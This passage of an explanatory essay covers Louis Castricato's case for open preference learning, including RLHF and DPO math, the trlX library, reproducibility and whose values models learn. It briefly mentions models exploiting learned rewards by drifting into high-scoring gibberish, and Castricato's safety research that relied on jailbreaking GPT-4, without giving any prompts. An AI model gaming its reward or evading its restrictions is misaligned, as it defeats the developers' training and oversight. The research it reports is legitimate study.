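# Louis Castricato's case for open preference learning and open models

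## Who Castricato is and what an open RLHF pipeline contains

Louis Castricato is a computer scientist who led CarperAI, a research group that in 2022 published an early open tool for training language models on human feedback. He later co-founded the alignment company Synth Labs and now runs Overworld, a Rhode Island startup that builds interactive simulated worlds. His earlier work centred on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that adjusts a model to produce answers people prefer. Companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into a chatbot like ChatGPT.

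He argues that the means of doing this should be open to people outside the largest laboratories. This combines three claims: outsiders should be able to repeat the training, people with different values should be able to choose what a model learns to prefer, and builders should be able to download and change models. Evidence for one claim does little to support the other two. For example, a lab can publish its training code without disclosing whose preferences it used.

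### From EleutherAI to Overworld

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a Discord server, an online group chat, whose members wanted to build a public replica of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Anyone could join, read the discussions and work on a project. Castricato has said he helped build the community. In *EleutherAI* (2022), Phang, Bradley, Castricato and two co-authors argued for doing research in full public view, including shaky conjectures and negative results. They conceded that some information does net harm once it spreads, and that a lab that talks in public cannot vet every discussion.

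CarperAI grew out of EleutherAI in 2022, around a training library called trlX that Castricato and Alex Havrilla had started. The group then joined Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image generator, where Castricato became head of large language models. Stewart and Dixit (2024), in *Why We Invested In Synth Labs*, credit him with shipping Stable Beluga 2 there, a 70-billion-parameter model built on Meta's Llama. He left in the summer of 2023 and returned to EleutherAI as a research scientist. He explained the move in Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF* by saying, "I long for the days of being an engineer."

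A project that Castricato and Nathan Lile had worked on inside EleutherAI soon became Synth Labs, a company that set out to sell software for evaluating and aligning models. Metz (2024), in *Microsoft, ex-Google CEO back startup that aims to make AI systems work*, reported the launch at the end of February 2024, with money from Microsoft's venture fund and a fund of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Lile was chief executive and Castricato was chief technology officer.

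In 2025, after quitting his doctorate at Brown University, he started Overworld. He gave his reason to the Associated Press in June 2026, in a story Fortune published as *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026): "We basically have passed the point of doing real fundamental LLM research." He said that what remained was applications. The article gives no evidence for this, and he had a company to build in his new field, so the claim is more useful for explaining his move than as a finding about language models. His public statements about preference learning (training a model from judgements that one answer is better than another) nearly all predate the move, coming from 2022 to early 2024, when that was his job.

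Castricato seems to have kept his preference for openness after moving from language models to world models. Posting as lcastricato on the forum Hacker News in January 2026, he wrote in *Waypoint 1.1, a local-first world model for interactive simulation* that world models would move fastest with "local execution, open tooling, and fast community-driven iteration", as language models had.

### What he has said himself

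Most of Castricato's opinions on RLHF, in his own words, come from a single conversation of almost an hour and a half with Nathan Lambert, an RLHF researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects. Lambert recorded it on "the 27th", and their opening discussion of the row over Google's Gemini image generator places it in February 2024. The transcript is machine-generated and only lightly corrected. It still has "ROHF" for RLHF and "Luther AI" for EleutherAI, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on its exact wording.

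Lambert, the host, and Castricato, his guest, know each other well and mostly agree, which makes it easy to credit Castricato with Lambert's ideas. For example, Lambert made one of the best arguments in the conversation, about a user who likes Anthropic's constitution (the written list of principles the company uses to train its models) but wants to remove one principle. Castricato agreed in somewhat vaguer terms, saying this was part of the benefit Synth Labs was building towards.

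There is little signed material from Castricato outside the interview. *trlX* (Castricato, 2023) is a one-page workshop abstract and biography. The EleutherAI paper has five authors. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an explainer from December 2022, is by Lambert, Castricato, Leandro von Werra and Havrilla. Because both of these are co-written, nobody outside the two groups can tell which sentences are his.

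The announcement in which CarperAI promised to "democratize" the training of models to follow instructions has no named author. In February 2024, Metz paraphrased Castricato as wanting to democratize access to alignment tools, but the article's direct quotation about letting customers decide what alignment means is from Lile. "Democratize" is the word that best sums up the case, but neither source directly quotes Castricato using it. Overworld's press release of January 2026 does quote him on putting the company's model "in the hands of researchers, engineers, and builders", and Pulse 2.0's *Overworld* reprinted the sentence. Stewart and Dixit, who supply his job titles at Synth Labs, work for Microsoft's fund and were explaining their own investment.

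Most of his informal writing is hard for outsiders to find. Lambert said he could scroll through Signal and Discord for ten minutes and see nothing but RLHF "hot takes" from the two of them. Castricato told listeners that the only record of one claim about bias in a data set was "a random discord message". His profile on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, lists one article, the 2022 explainer. He also has an account on X, but outsiders can find very little of his side of these discussions beyond some short Hacker News posts about Overworld. He does not appear to have published a long case for openness under his own name.

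### How RLHF works

After pretraining, a language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in text like its training data. Lambert observes in the interview that if someone says hello to such a model, it may well continue in the style of the internet's worst forums. RLHF starts from this model, or from a version already trained on example answers, and changes the probabilities of what it writes.

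The raw material is preference data. The developer takes a prompt, has the model write two answers, and asks a person which is better. The person compares the answers instead of marking each out of ten because, as Hugging Face's explainer points out, people use scales differently, which makes their marks noisy and hard to combine. The explainer put the usual amount at about 50,000 labelled samples and said even that was probably more than academic labs could afford. In 2024 Lambert put the figure at 50,000 to 100,000 samples for open projects and about 1.5 million for Meta's Llama 2, and guessed perhaps 10 million for closed models such as Gemini.

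The developer next trains a reward model, usually a second language model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 95% if A scores three points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the predictions. The formula also doesn't distinguish disagreement among annotators from one person's uncertainty. If 73% of annotators prefer A, the best fit is a one-point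 gap, the same as if a single person had been slightly unsure.

The last stage trains the language model to write answers that score well. Left to itself this goes wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation, and the language model can drift into gibberish that happens to get a high score. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, which they call the reference. The quantity to maximise is

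average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training (its "policy") and π_ref the reference. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. The number β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

In words, the trained model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability, multiplied up or down according to the reward and rescaled so that the total is one. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, and we ignore all other answers, a one-point reward gap in A's favor with β = 1 makes the trained model write A 73% of the time, the same split as among the annotators. With β = 0.1, it writes A about 22,000 times as often as B, so the choice of β can nearly eliminate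 a minority's preference from the output.

Nobody can compute this solution directly for a real model because there are too many possible answers. Early RLHF approached it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that has the model write answers, scores them with the reward model, changes the weights by a small, limited step, and repeats. This usually means running the language model together with a reward model, a frozen reference model and a network that estimates future reward.

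Direct preference optimization (DPO), which a Stanford group published in 2023, gets rid of the separate reward model by running the algebra backwards. Solve the formula above for the reward and you get

r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so when this goes into the Bradley-Terry formula the last term cancels:

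P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B) / π_ref(B))).

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model already supplies, so the developer can fit the model to the preference pairs by ordinary training, without building a reward model or generating answers during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk at MIT, Mitchell, one of the method's inventors, lists the gains as less computation, simpler code and less instability. Castricato said that, for users, DPO gives most of the benefit with a small fraction of the computing power, and that anyone who computes the reference probabilities in advance needs little more than the consumer graphics cards hobbyists already train on. He gave no measurements for this.

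He also thought that people had switched from PPO to DPO without changing their data. In his view the two call for different data sets, because PPO needs preference pairs that produce a good reward model, while DPO needs pairs from which the language model can directly learn what a better answer looks like.

### The parts a developer can open

"Open" can refer to several parts of this pipeline, which developers release in different combinations. EleutherAI says other researchers need models, datasets, evaluations and tools. For some of its models, it also publishes snapshots taken during training and the order of the training data. For RLHF, it is useful to divide the pipeline into six parts.

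| Part | What an outsider can do with it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Run the same procedure on another model, look for bugs, compare algorithms | The original result, without the data, starting model and settings |
| Preference data | Read what annotators chose, see which topics and groups are missing, add or remove examples and retrain | Who the annotators were and what instructions they had, unless the developer publishes that too |
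| Reward model | Score any answer and probe what training favoured | The individual judgements behind the scores |
| Weights | Run the model privately, examine its insides, train it further, undo earlier training | How the developer produced that behaviour |
| Evaluations | Repeat the developer's tests and put other models through them | Behaviour that the tests do not cover |
| Licence | Use, alter, share or sell the rest, within its terms | Anything the developer has not released |

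The table makes preference data look a little more useful than it is. Castricato described training several models on the same RLHF data set, each with a different random 10% removed. The models behaved differently, but he found it extremely hard to say how, and almost impossible to say which of the missing examples was responsible. He recalled this unpublished experiment in conversation and gave no numbers. If he is right, someone with the complete data set can change a model's values by trial and error long before they can explain them.

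Reward models are the part that developers have been slowest to share. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, noted that outsiders had attacked and tested finished chatbots at length, while most of the reward models behind them had been neither released nor rigorously evaluated. They regarded reward modelling as the stage where values enter the system. With DPO there is no separate reward model to publish, but anyone who has the reference weights as well as the final trained weights can compute the log ratio in the formula above. This gives a score for any answer, up to a scale factor and a per-prompt constant, which can't be recovered from the final weights alone.

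Publishing an evaluation can ruin it. Castricato said that once researchers publish a test of model safety, everybody optimises for it, and what remains is "a useless stack of papers". A private test stays useful longer, but outsiders have to trust whoever runs it. Between these options, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) proposed standards for auditing and disclosure under which a developer could answer for its training without releasing every part of it.

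The licence is the easiest part to overlook because it adds no technical ability, but it can limit who may use the other parts. In a Hacker News thread that the user avaer started in January 2026, somebody asked Castricato whether Overworld's medium-sized model would have the same permissive Apache licence as the small one. He answered that it would have a Creative Commons licence that rules out commercial use, though the company might loosen that later, and that the small model was the one "for builders and hackers".

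## Opening the training code so that others can repeat the work

In October 2022, a week after releasing the training library trlX, CarperAI announced that it would use human feedback to train a large language model to follow instructions, and would publish the model. OpenAI had already shown that this training worked with its InstructGPT models, whose answers people preferred to those of models 100 times larger trained without feedback. CarperAI complained that such models were "either locked behind APIs or not released". An API lets customers send text to a model and get text back, but doesn't let them see the weights, the reward model or the data. Academics, hobbyists and small companies could therefore use the models, but couldn't study how they were trained or change them.

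EleutherAI and a startup called Multi were to train the model, the data companies Scale and Humanloop would help collect the feedback, and Hugging Face would host the result. CarperAI called the planned model "chinchilla-optimal", meaning its size and amount of training text would follow a DeepMind finding on how best to use a fixed amount of computing power. The announcement didn't give a size or a date, though The Decoder's *CarperAI wants to bring a more secure open source alternative to GPT-3* said the model would be at GPT-3's level.

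CarperAI seems never to have released the model it promised. In June 2026 its Hugging Face page listed 14 models. The ten most recently updated included models for editing code, variants of EleutherAI's Pythia and checkpoints for summarising Reddit posts, but none was as large as the promised one.

Instead, April 2023 brought StableVicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model that Stability AI called the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with RLHF. Its makers started from Vicuna, a chatbot version of Meta's LLaMA, and trained it further on three sets of example conversations. People had written one set, and OpenAI's models had generated the other two, which held about 490,000 examples. The team then used trlX to train a reward model on about 517,000 public preference judgements and to run PPO against it. Users could download only the differences between StableVicuna's weights and LLaMA's,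 so they had to apply to Meta for LLaMA's weights. According to the European Open Source AI Index, Meta had also not disclosed LLaMA's pretraining data. The open alternative to models behind APIs therefore depended on Meta's permission and on text from OpenAI's API.

### How trlX works

CarperAI did release the library, and it did what CarperAI had said it would. A user gives trlX a model and a source of reward, which can be either a function that scores the model's output or a data set of answers already scored. In a toy example on the project's documentation page, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, the function counts how often GPT-2 writes "cats". To do RLHF, a user replaces that function with a reward model.

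Given a scoring function, trlX runs PPO, in which the model keeps generating new answers and learning from their scores. Given a scored data set, it runs implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which trains the model without generating new answers. ILQL learns to estimate how much reward the rest of the answer is likely to receive after each possible next word. When the trained model generates text, those estimates raise or lower the probability of each word.

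The main account of trlX is a 2023 EMNLP paper by first author Alexander Havrilla, Castricato and others. For ILQL, they scored every preferred answer +1 and every rejected answer −1. This worked better than using a reward model's scores. They thought this was because the reward model sometimes ranked the two answers in the wrong order.

A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so trlX offers several ways to divide the work. Data parallelism gives each GPU its own examples and a full copy of the model, while sharding spreads the stored weights across GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer, pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs, and sequence parallelism splits a long text across GPUs. The team used these methods to train models of up to 70 billion parameters, a size they called unprecedented for open-source RLHF.

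The library also has two ways to reduce the computing resources needed for training. The first, called Hydra, freezes the lower layers of the model and lets the policy, the value network (which estimates future reward) and the reference model share them. In tests on a simple sentiment task, the team could freeze about half the layers without losing reward, and the larger models needed nearly 50% less memory. The second, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, LoRA trained 0.03% of the parameters and used a third of the memory. Training a 20-billion-parameter model with ILQL took 156 minutes on 32 GPUs. With LoRA on the last eight layers, the model reached almost the same reward in 28 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about an eleventh of the GPU time.

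### What the trlX experiments found

Castricato and his co-authors tested the library by trying to repeat two well-known results. The first was OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts. They fine-tuned models of four sizes, from 440 million to 20 billion parameters, on 129,772 posts, and trained a reward model on 92,534 comparisons. They then applied PPO and ILQL and asked human annotators to choose between each model's summary and one from a fine-tuned model of the same size without RLHF. At about 6 billion and 20 billion parameters, annotators preferred the PPO model's summary more than 70% of the time. ILQL did slightly worse but used much less computing.

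The second test used Anthropic's public data on helpful answers, with models from 160 million to 20 billion parameters. Both PPO and ILQL beat the fine-tuned model at least 60% of the time at every size. The authors concluded that their win rates were comparable to those in the original papers. The comparison is loose because the baselines differ. OpenAI's summarisation figure, for example, came from comparing its model with human-written summaries. The results still show that a group outside the big labs could get the method to work on public data.

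OpenAI had reported an "alignment tax", a drop in benchmark scores after training on human feedback, but had not published results for reinforcement learning alone. The trlX team tested the stages separately. Before any of this training, their 20-billion-parameter model answered 25.9% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, it scored 4.1%. When they skipped that stage and applied reinforcement learning (PPO) directly to the raw model, it scored 22.7%. In their setup, most of the drop came from supervised fine-tuning. This comparison is the paper's best support for the access argument, since a customer of OpenAI's API could not have run it.

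### What it takes to run the code

The October 2022 announcement named hobbyists and academics among the people whom closed models shut out. But Castricato told Interconnects in 2024 that he had always designed trlX for companies with something like a thousand GPUs and an engineering team. When ChatGPT came out and interest surged, bloggers turned up wanting help with a 400-million-parameter model while he was training one a hundred times larger.

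Castricato said CarperAI typically used about 100 GPUs to run PPO on models of 70 to 100 billion parameters. The code needed many tricks at that scale, such as training the value network for a while before updating the language model. The team also used different software for generating answers and for training the model, and he didn't think they ever found an efficient way to copy the changing weights from one to the other. He concluded that PPO "just doesn't make sense" for "random hackers", and recommended DPO to them.

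DPO needs less memory than PPO. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 140 gigabytes. PPO with a separate value network holds four such models if they are all the same size: the policy, the value network, the reward model and the reference. DPO needs only the policy if the developer has computed the reference probabilities beforehand. Training a model takes more memory than storing it. With the common Adam optimizer, each parameter in training needs about 16 bytes for its weights, gradients and running averages. PPO trains both the policy and the value network, while DPO trains only the policy.

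| 70-billion-parameter model | PPO with separate value network | DPO with precomputed reference |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in memory | 4 | 1 |
| Weights alone | 560 GB | 140 GB |
| Weights plus training state | 2,520 GB | 1,120 GB |
| 80 GB GPUs needed to hold that | 32 | 14 |

These figures leave out the memory for processing the text, which is part of why real runs need more GPUs. The gap in weights is four to one, but it falls to a little over two to one once we count the training state. Hydra and LoRA also narrow the gap by letting the policy, value network and reference share most of their weights. DPO also saves time because it skips writing new answers, which can take ten times as long as learning from them, according to the trlX paper.

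DPO also needs less trial and error than PPO. Castricato said the secret of good PPO was early stopping, which meant launching perhaps 300 runs, killing 99% of them after the first few updates, and keeping the three that looked promising. Someone who has the code but not the spare GPUs can't work this way.

Even so, hobbyists still can't train a 70-billion-parameter model. A gaming card like Nvidia's 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA. The trlX results also don't provide the measurement missing from Castricato's case for DPO, because the experiments tested ILQL. He thought ILQL might have become the standard method if it had come out a week after ChatGPT. But when he and his colleagues tried it again for a paper in early 2024, they couldn't find settings that made it work, so they used DPO.

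### Repeating other people's results

Castricato's argument for repeatability draws mostly on problems in his own work. One was the experiment in which he removed different tenths of the preference data and couldn't trace the effects. He didn't say whether he had also trained several models on the complete data, a control that matters because two runs on identical data can differ by chance. Outsiders can add the control if they have the code and the data, though this takes more training runs. They can't do the experiment at all with a closed model.

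Another problem was that closed models change. Castricato was doing safety research that relied on "jailbreaking" GPT-4, or wording a prompt so that the model ignores its restrictions. He told Interconnects that once he found a prompt that worked, he had about a week to redo all his results before OpenAI patched it. Downloaded weights don't change, so a later researcher can test the same model. Researchers still need to study closed models, which many people use and which may fail in other ways.

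He was also sceptical of "self-rewarding" methods, in which a language model judges its own answers and trains on those judgements. He suspected that they did well mainly on benchmarks for which their inventors had carefully prepared prompts and data, but he offered no test of this. Lambert argued that researchers should release the trained models so that others could look for odd behaviour. To show how fragile benchmarks were, Castricato recalled that his team at Stability AI had put a phrase about being an AI agent trained by OpenAI in front of the text in an evaluation, and the scores went up.

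His own research also relied on OpenAI's GPT-4. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, trained a model to avoid any topic that its instructions ruled out. GPT-4 generated the list of everyday topics and about 2,500 pairs of things to contrast, such as Nike and Adidas. An open model, Stable Beluga 2, wrote the conversations. GPT-4 judged whether the trained models had mentioned the forbidden topic, and people checked a subset of its judgements. The 13-billion-parameter model mentioned it 15% of the time, down from 34% before training. GPT-4, which was judging its own answers, mentioned it 13% of the time.

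Castricato said there were "so many issues using any OpenAI model in any research pipeline", and that he switched to GPT-4 as a judge only after checking that its verdicts agreed with human ones. He also warned that this agreement might hold only for a narrow test set. The trlX paper has a similar weakness because it used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write some of its training prompts. OpenAI withdrew that model in January 2024, so anyone repeating the work can't generate those prompts again in the same way and needs the saved ones.

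Castricato and colleagues used about 2,000 hours on Nvidia A100 GPUs to produce the final data set for the Pink Elephants paper, and 20,000 to 30,000 hours on prototyping. They shared their models, code and method for generating the data, so others could skip most of the prototyping.

CarperAI did not share everything it learned. Lambert said in the interview that the group had also done RLHF for private industry under non-disclosure agreements, and that he wouldn't ask about it. Castricato answered his question about scaling PPO but did not discuss the private work, so outsiders can't tell how much of the group's practical knowledge ended up in trlX.

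### Open post-training after trlX

The last change to trlX dates from 8 January 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. A later Ecosyste.ms snapshot showed 99 open issues. The licence lets anyone copy and revive the code, but other libraries have taken its place. Publishing the code did help while trlX was active. According to the notes for its final release, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, a first-time contributor, Tobias Norlund, fixed a bug in the ratio that PPO uses to limit each update. The notes don't describe how much the bug had affected earlier results.

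Castricato later contributed to a release of training data. *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025), which he wrote with ten co-authors from Synth Labs and Stanford, released 251,122 maths problems for reinforcement learning. The problems suit a kind of training that needs no preference data, in which a program compares the model's answer with the correct one and gives a reward if they match.

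Albalak and colleagues began with about 643,000 problems from public collections. They removed duplicates, proofs, questions with several parts and others that a program couldn't easily check. They also removed multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the right option without reasoning, but rewrote 47,010 of them as open questions. To catch wrong answer keys in several collections, they had a small Llama model try each problem 64 times and a large one try many of them five to eight times, for about 31 million attempts in all. They kept a problem if either model reached the listed answer at least once. The team admitted that this filter could keep problems whose listed answer was a common mistake and throw out problems that were too hard for the models. They published the filtering code along with the data, so someone with a stronger model can redo the step.

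Other groups now release nearly the whole training process. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, came with its training code and separate public data sets for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. AMD's *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release for a smaller model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss project, includes a 70-billion-parameter model, the size trlX had reached in 2023. This time the release also includes the training data, the preference pairs and checkpoints from intermediate stages.

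Researchers have used these releases. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how training text about AI affects a model's behaviour, reused Olmo 3's 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined six open-weight models, but could follow the effects of post-training stage by stage only in the three Olmo and Apertus models, whose developers had published the intermediate checkpoints.

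Rerunning the training itself is a harder test for outsiders. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a mostly successful attempt using the Allen Institute's scripts for OLMo 2, an earlier model. The version of the code the researchers used lacked a configuration file for DPO, so they copied one from another version. It also averaged the training loss by default, whereas the institute's own run had summed it. The researchers could spot this difference only because the institute had also published its logs and commands.

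Open reward models have improved more unevenly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, the standard test, shared a base model or had very similar training data, and concluded that progress had stalled since September 2024. Having many open models doesn't help much if they all make the same mistakes. The Skywork team released new reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced a harder test with human-written prompts not used in other evaluations.

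In *Rufus-Air*, Amazon researchers Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used one of the Skywork models in a complete training recipe. They started from the public base weights of GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model with 106 billion parameters, and trained it in eight stages without hiring new annotators. For fine-tuning they used 17 public data sets, many of them containing answers generated by open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, whereas StableVicuna had relied on OpenAI's API. The resulting model scored 76.9% on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 33.6% for the developer's own finished version of GLM-4.5-Air. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, it scored 65.6% against 50.6%, but it did worse at creative writing.

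RLHF came last, because a learned reward is the easiest kind for a model to exploit. The team took 75,815 prompts from the same Anthropic collection that trlX had used, ignored the human preferences attached to them, and used the Skywork model to score new answers. This raised the win rate on a set of hard prompts from 83% to 89%. Chang and colleagues also reported what failed; for example, training on the unfiltered prompts made the model worse at coding.

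They described the computing needs as small enough for teams outside the frontier labs. Yet supervised fine-tuning alone used 512 GPUs for about 13 days, roughly 160,000 GPU-hours, and the later stages used 64 to 256 GPUs. The search stage also trained with an internal search engine, which outsiders would have to replace. Amazon can afford this, but few of the academics and hobbyists CarperAI had in mind could. Those groups would do better to start from a checkpoint like those from Apertus, whose fine-tuning someone else has already paid for, and run only the preference stage.

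## Who chooses the values a model learns

Someone who reruns a lab's training code on the lab's data gets a model with roughly the lab's preferences. Castricato's second complaint is about where those preferences come from. His argument, pieced together from remarks scattered through his interview, is that preference data reflects the outlook of the people who write it, and a few labs write most of the data that matters. People who use these labs' models can neither read nor change that data. Alignment should therefore draw on many communities.

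Castricato never laid out the argument in this order. The last step needs a value judgement, because someone could accept the other steps and still prefer to have the values chosen by a small group that the public can hold to account. He made his own judgement plain when he told Interconnects that he wanted a wide range of views on alignment rather than "some mega labs saying, here's what we say alignment is".

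McNulty (2024), in *Founders Feature*, quotes Castricato's co-founder Nathan Lile as saying that the difficulty of post-training had concentrated expertise "within a handful of large AI labs". This is a narrower point about expertise, which a lab could share while still choosing the values itself.

### The data he had in mind

Castricato's main example was HH, Anthropic's public collection of judgements on helpful and harmless answers, which his team had used to test trlX. He thought the annotators were South African, but he had found nothing in the data suggesting that and an "insane amount" suggesting they were American. His explanation was that people in San Francisco had written the prompts and had unintentionally limited the judgements to things that matter there.

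Castricato made this claim in an old Discord chat and gave no counts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists HH as having 169,352 English-language comparisons from 115 annotators. The public data doesn't show which annotator made which choice, so nobody can use it to sort the judgements by nationality and check his claim. If he was wrong and the annotators were American, that would explain why the data reads as American. Either way, 115 people is a small group for a data set that so many developers have reused.

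He also mentioned discussing RLHF for Korean with a friend in South Korea. He said that even work on what a good constitution for Korean users would look like was either missing or kept inside companies like Naver and Samsung. This problem is slightly different from the one with HH, because Naver and Samsung are Korean companies and Koreans may well be choosing the values, but researchers outside those companies can't see or build on the work.

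### How a majority takes over

Suppose a developer does recruit raters from different places. Standard RLHF still fits one score to all of them. Say 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If the starting model is equally likely to write either answer, and we ignore all others, the trained model's odds of writing A are

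exp(0.405 / β) = 1.5^(1/β).

With β = 0.1, the odds of A over B are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the model writes A 98% of the time. The 40% who prefer B get it in about one reply out of 60.

Now split the raters into two communities. In the first, 90% prefer A. In the second, 30% do. An equal mix gives the 60% above, but the developer could easily recruit a different mix:

| Share of raters from the first community | Raters who prefer A | Model writes A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
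|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1/4 | 45% | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 1/6 | 40% | 40% | 31% | 2% |

The top and bottom rows differ only in whom the developer hired, and each person's preferences are the same in both. At β = 0.1, that difference changes the model's usual answer from A to B. Real training doesn't reach the exact solution, so the table shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

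In a separate Interconnects post, Lambert suggested one way around this, which is to record some characteristics of each rater and feed them to the reward model along with the answer. The reward model could then give A a high score for the first community and a low one for the second. He also pointed out that economists in social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences, had worked on such problems long before RLHF researchers ran into them.

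### What alignment does to a model's outlook

In the interview, Castricato cited as evidence a paper released a few days earlier. He remembered it as showing that most aligned models have the preferences of Western men, and thought it had focused on race, nationality and sex. The paper, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), actually tested English dialects, languages and national opinions. It used nine 7-billion-parameter models, all from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

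The researchers tested dialects by giving the models transcripts of American, Indian and Nigerian speakers playing a word-guessing game and asking for the secret word. Before alignment, the models got roughly 5% to 8% correct for all three groups. Alignment improved accuracy for every dialect but most for American English, and the gap grew from about 1% to as much as 17.1%.

For opinions, they compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. The original Llama 2 agreed with Nigerians 2.5% more than with Americans, while the chat version agreed with Americans 3.5% more. Agreement with Germans and Australians didn't change significantly relative to agreement with Americans.

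Other results in the paper fit Castricato's argument less well. Alignment improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested, even though the developers were targeting English. The reward model behind one chatbot, Starling, rated the United States above 99.4% of other countries on questions such as which has the best flag, but the chatbot didn't learn this ranking. Most of the dialect gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning on example answers, before any preference data was used.

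Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found the same thing when they trained newer models themselves. At many points during training, they asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each reply as supporting, neutral or opposed. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral reply on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on the Alpaca data set instead made the model more likely to support immigration.

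Preference training on UltraFeedback, a popular public data set, then usually changed the models' stances much less. The preferred and rejected answers in such data tend to express almost the same values, so the model learns little about values from comparing them. When the researchers built pairs that did differ in values, preference training changed the models' stances. The pooling example above therefore applies only when raters choose between answers that express different values.

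Castricato's first premise seems right about training data in general but overstates the role of preference data. It also matters who wrote the example answers. The answers in WildChat came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Bhatia and colleagues suspect that this is why the dataset made models so neutral. Similarly, GPT-4 supplied the preference judgements for three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied. Developers who train on such data can pass on a closed lab's outlook even if they publish all of it.

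Zhang and colleagues show how narrow that outlook can be. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday requests. Some answers leaned religious or traditional and others secular; some stressed security and others self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. The team then gave the same requests to 21 leading models. In English, nearly all the models' answers were secular and self-expressive, and they matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

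This supports Castricato's complaint but undermines his remedy, because raters from many communities can only choose between answers that a model has written. When the models wrote four answers to a request in the usual way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time. Asking a single model to write four answers reflecting "diverse values" raised that to 60%. Models trained on the more varied answers could learn any of the four leanings, beating the original model about 70% to 90% of the time. Models trained on the usual answers did little better than chance. The same GPT-4o judge chose the preferred answers and graded the results, so these figures measure how well a model learns the judge's idea of a value, which may differ from that of people who hold the value.

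*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* provides more direct evidence that the choice of raters matters. Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, all on answers to prompts about gender. They trained separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. The models in each pair differed by about 3 to 5 percentage points on toxicity or emotional awareness, which is a real effect but too small to amount to a different set of values.

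How the team handled disagreement made more difference. Training on every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than training on the majority vote. But each answer had about three raters, so taking the majority vote also left the model with fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap.

### Training a model to take rules from its user

Castricato proposed fixing fewer values during training. He hoped for models that allowed "swapping rules in and out during inference", meaning while people are using them, so that two people could get different behaviour from the same weights. His Pink Elephants paper tried this with a simple rule against mentioning a particular topic.

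The paper's method, Direct Principle Feedback, is a shortened form of Anthropic's constitutional AI. In Anthropic's version, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers to follow a written principle, then trains on the rewrites. It next produces new answers, which a person or another model ranks, and trains again on the rankings. Castricato and colleagues noticed that an answer and its rewrite already make a preference pair, so they left out the ranking. Their procedure had four steps:

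1. A model plans and writes a conversation in which a chatbot ends up mentioning a forbidden topic. For example, a chatbot for applicants to British universities might start praising Stanford.
2. The model criticises the chatbot's last reply and rewrites it without the topic.
3. Software discards faulty pairs, such as those in which the rewrite still mentions the topic.
4. DPO trains a chatbot to prefer the rewrite when its instructions rule out that topic.

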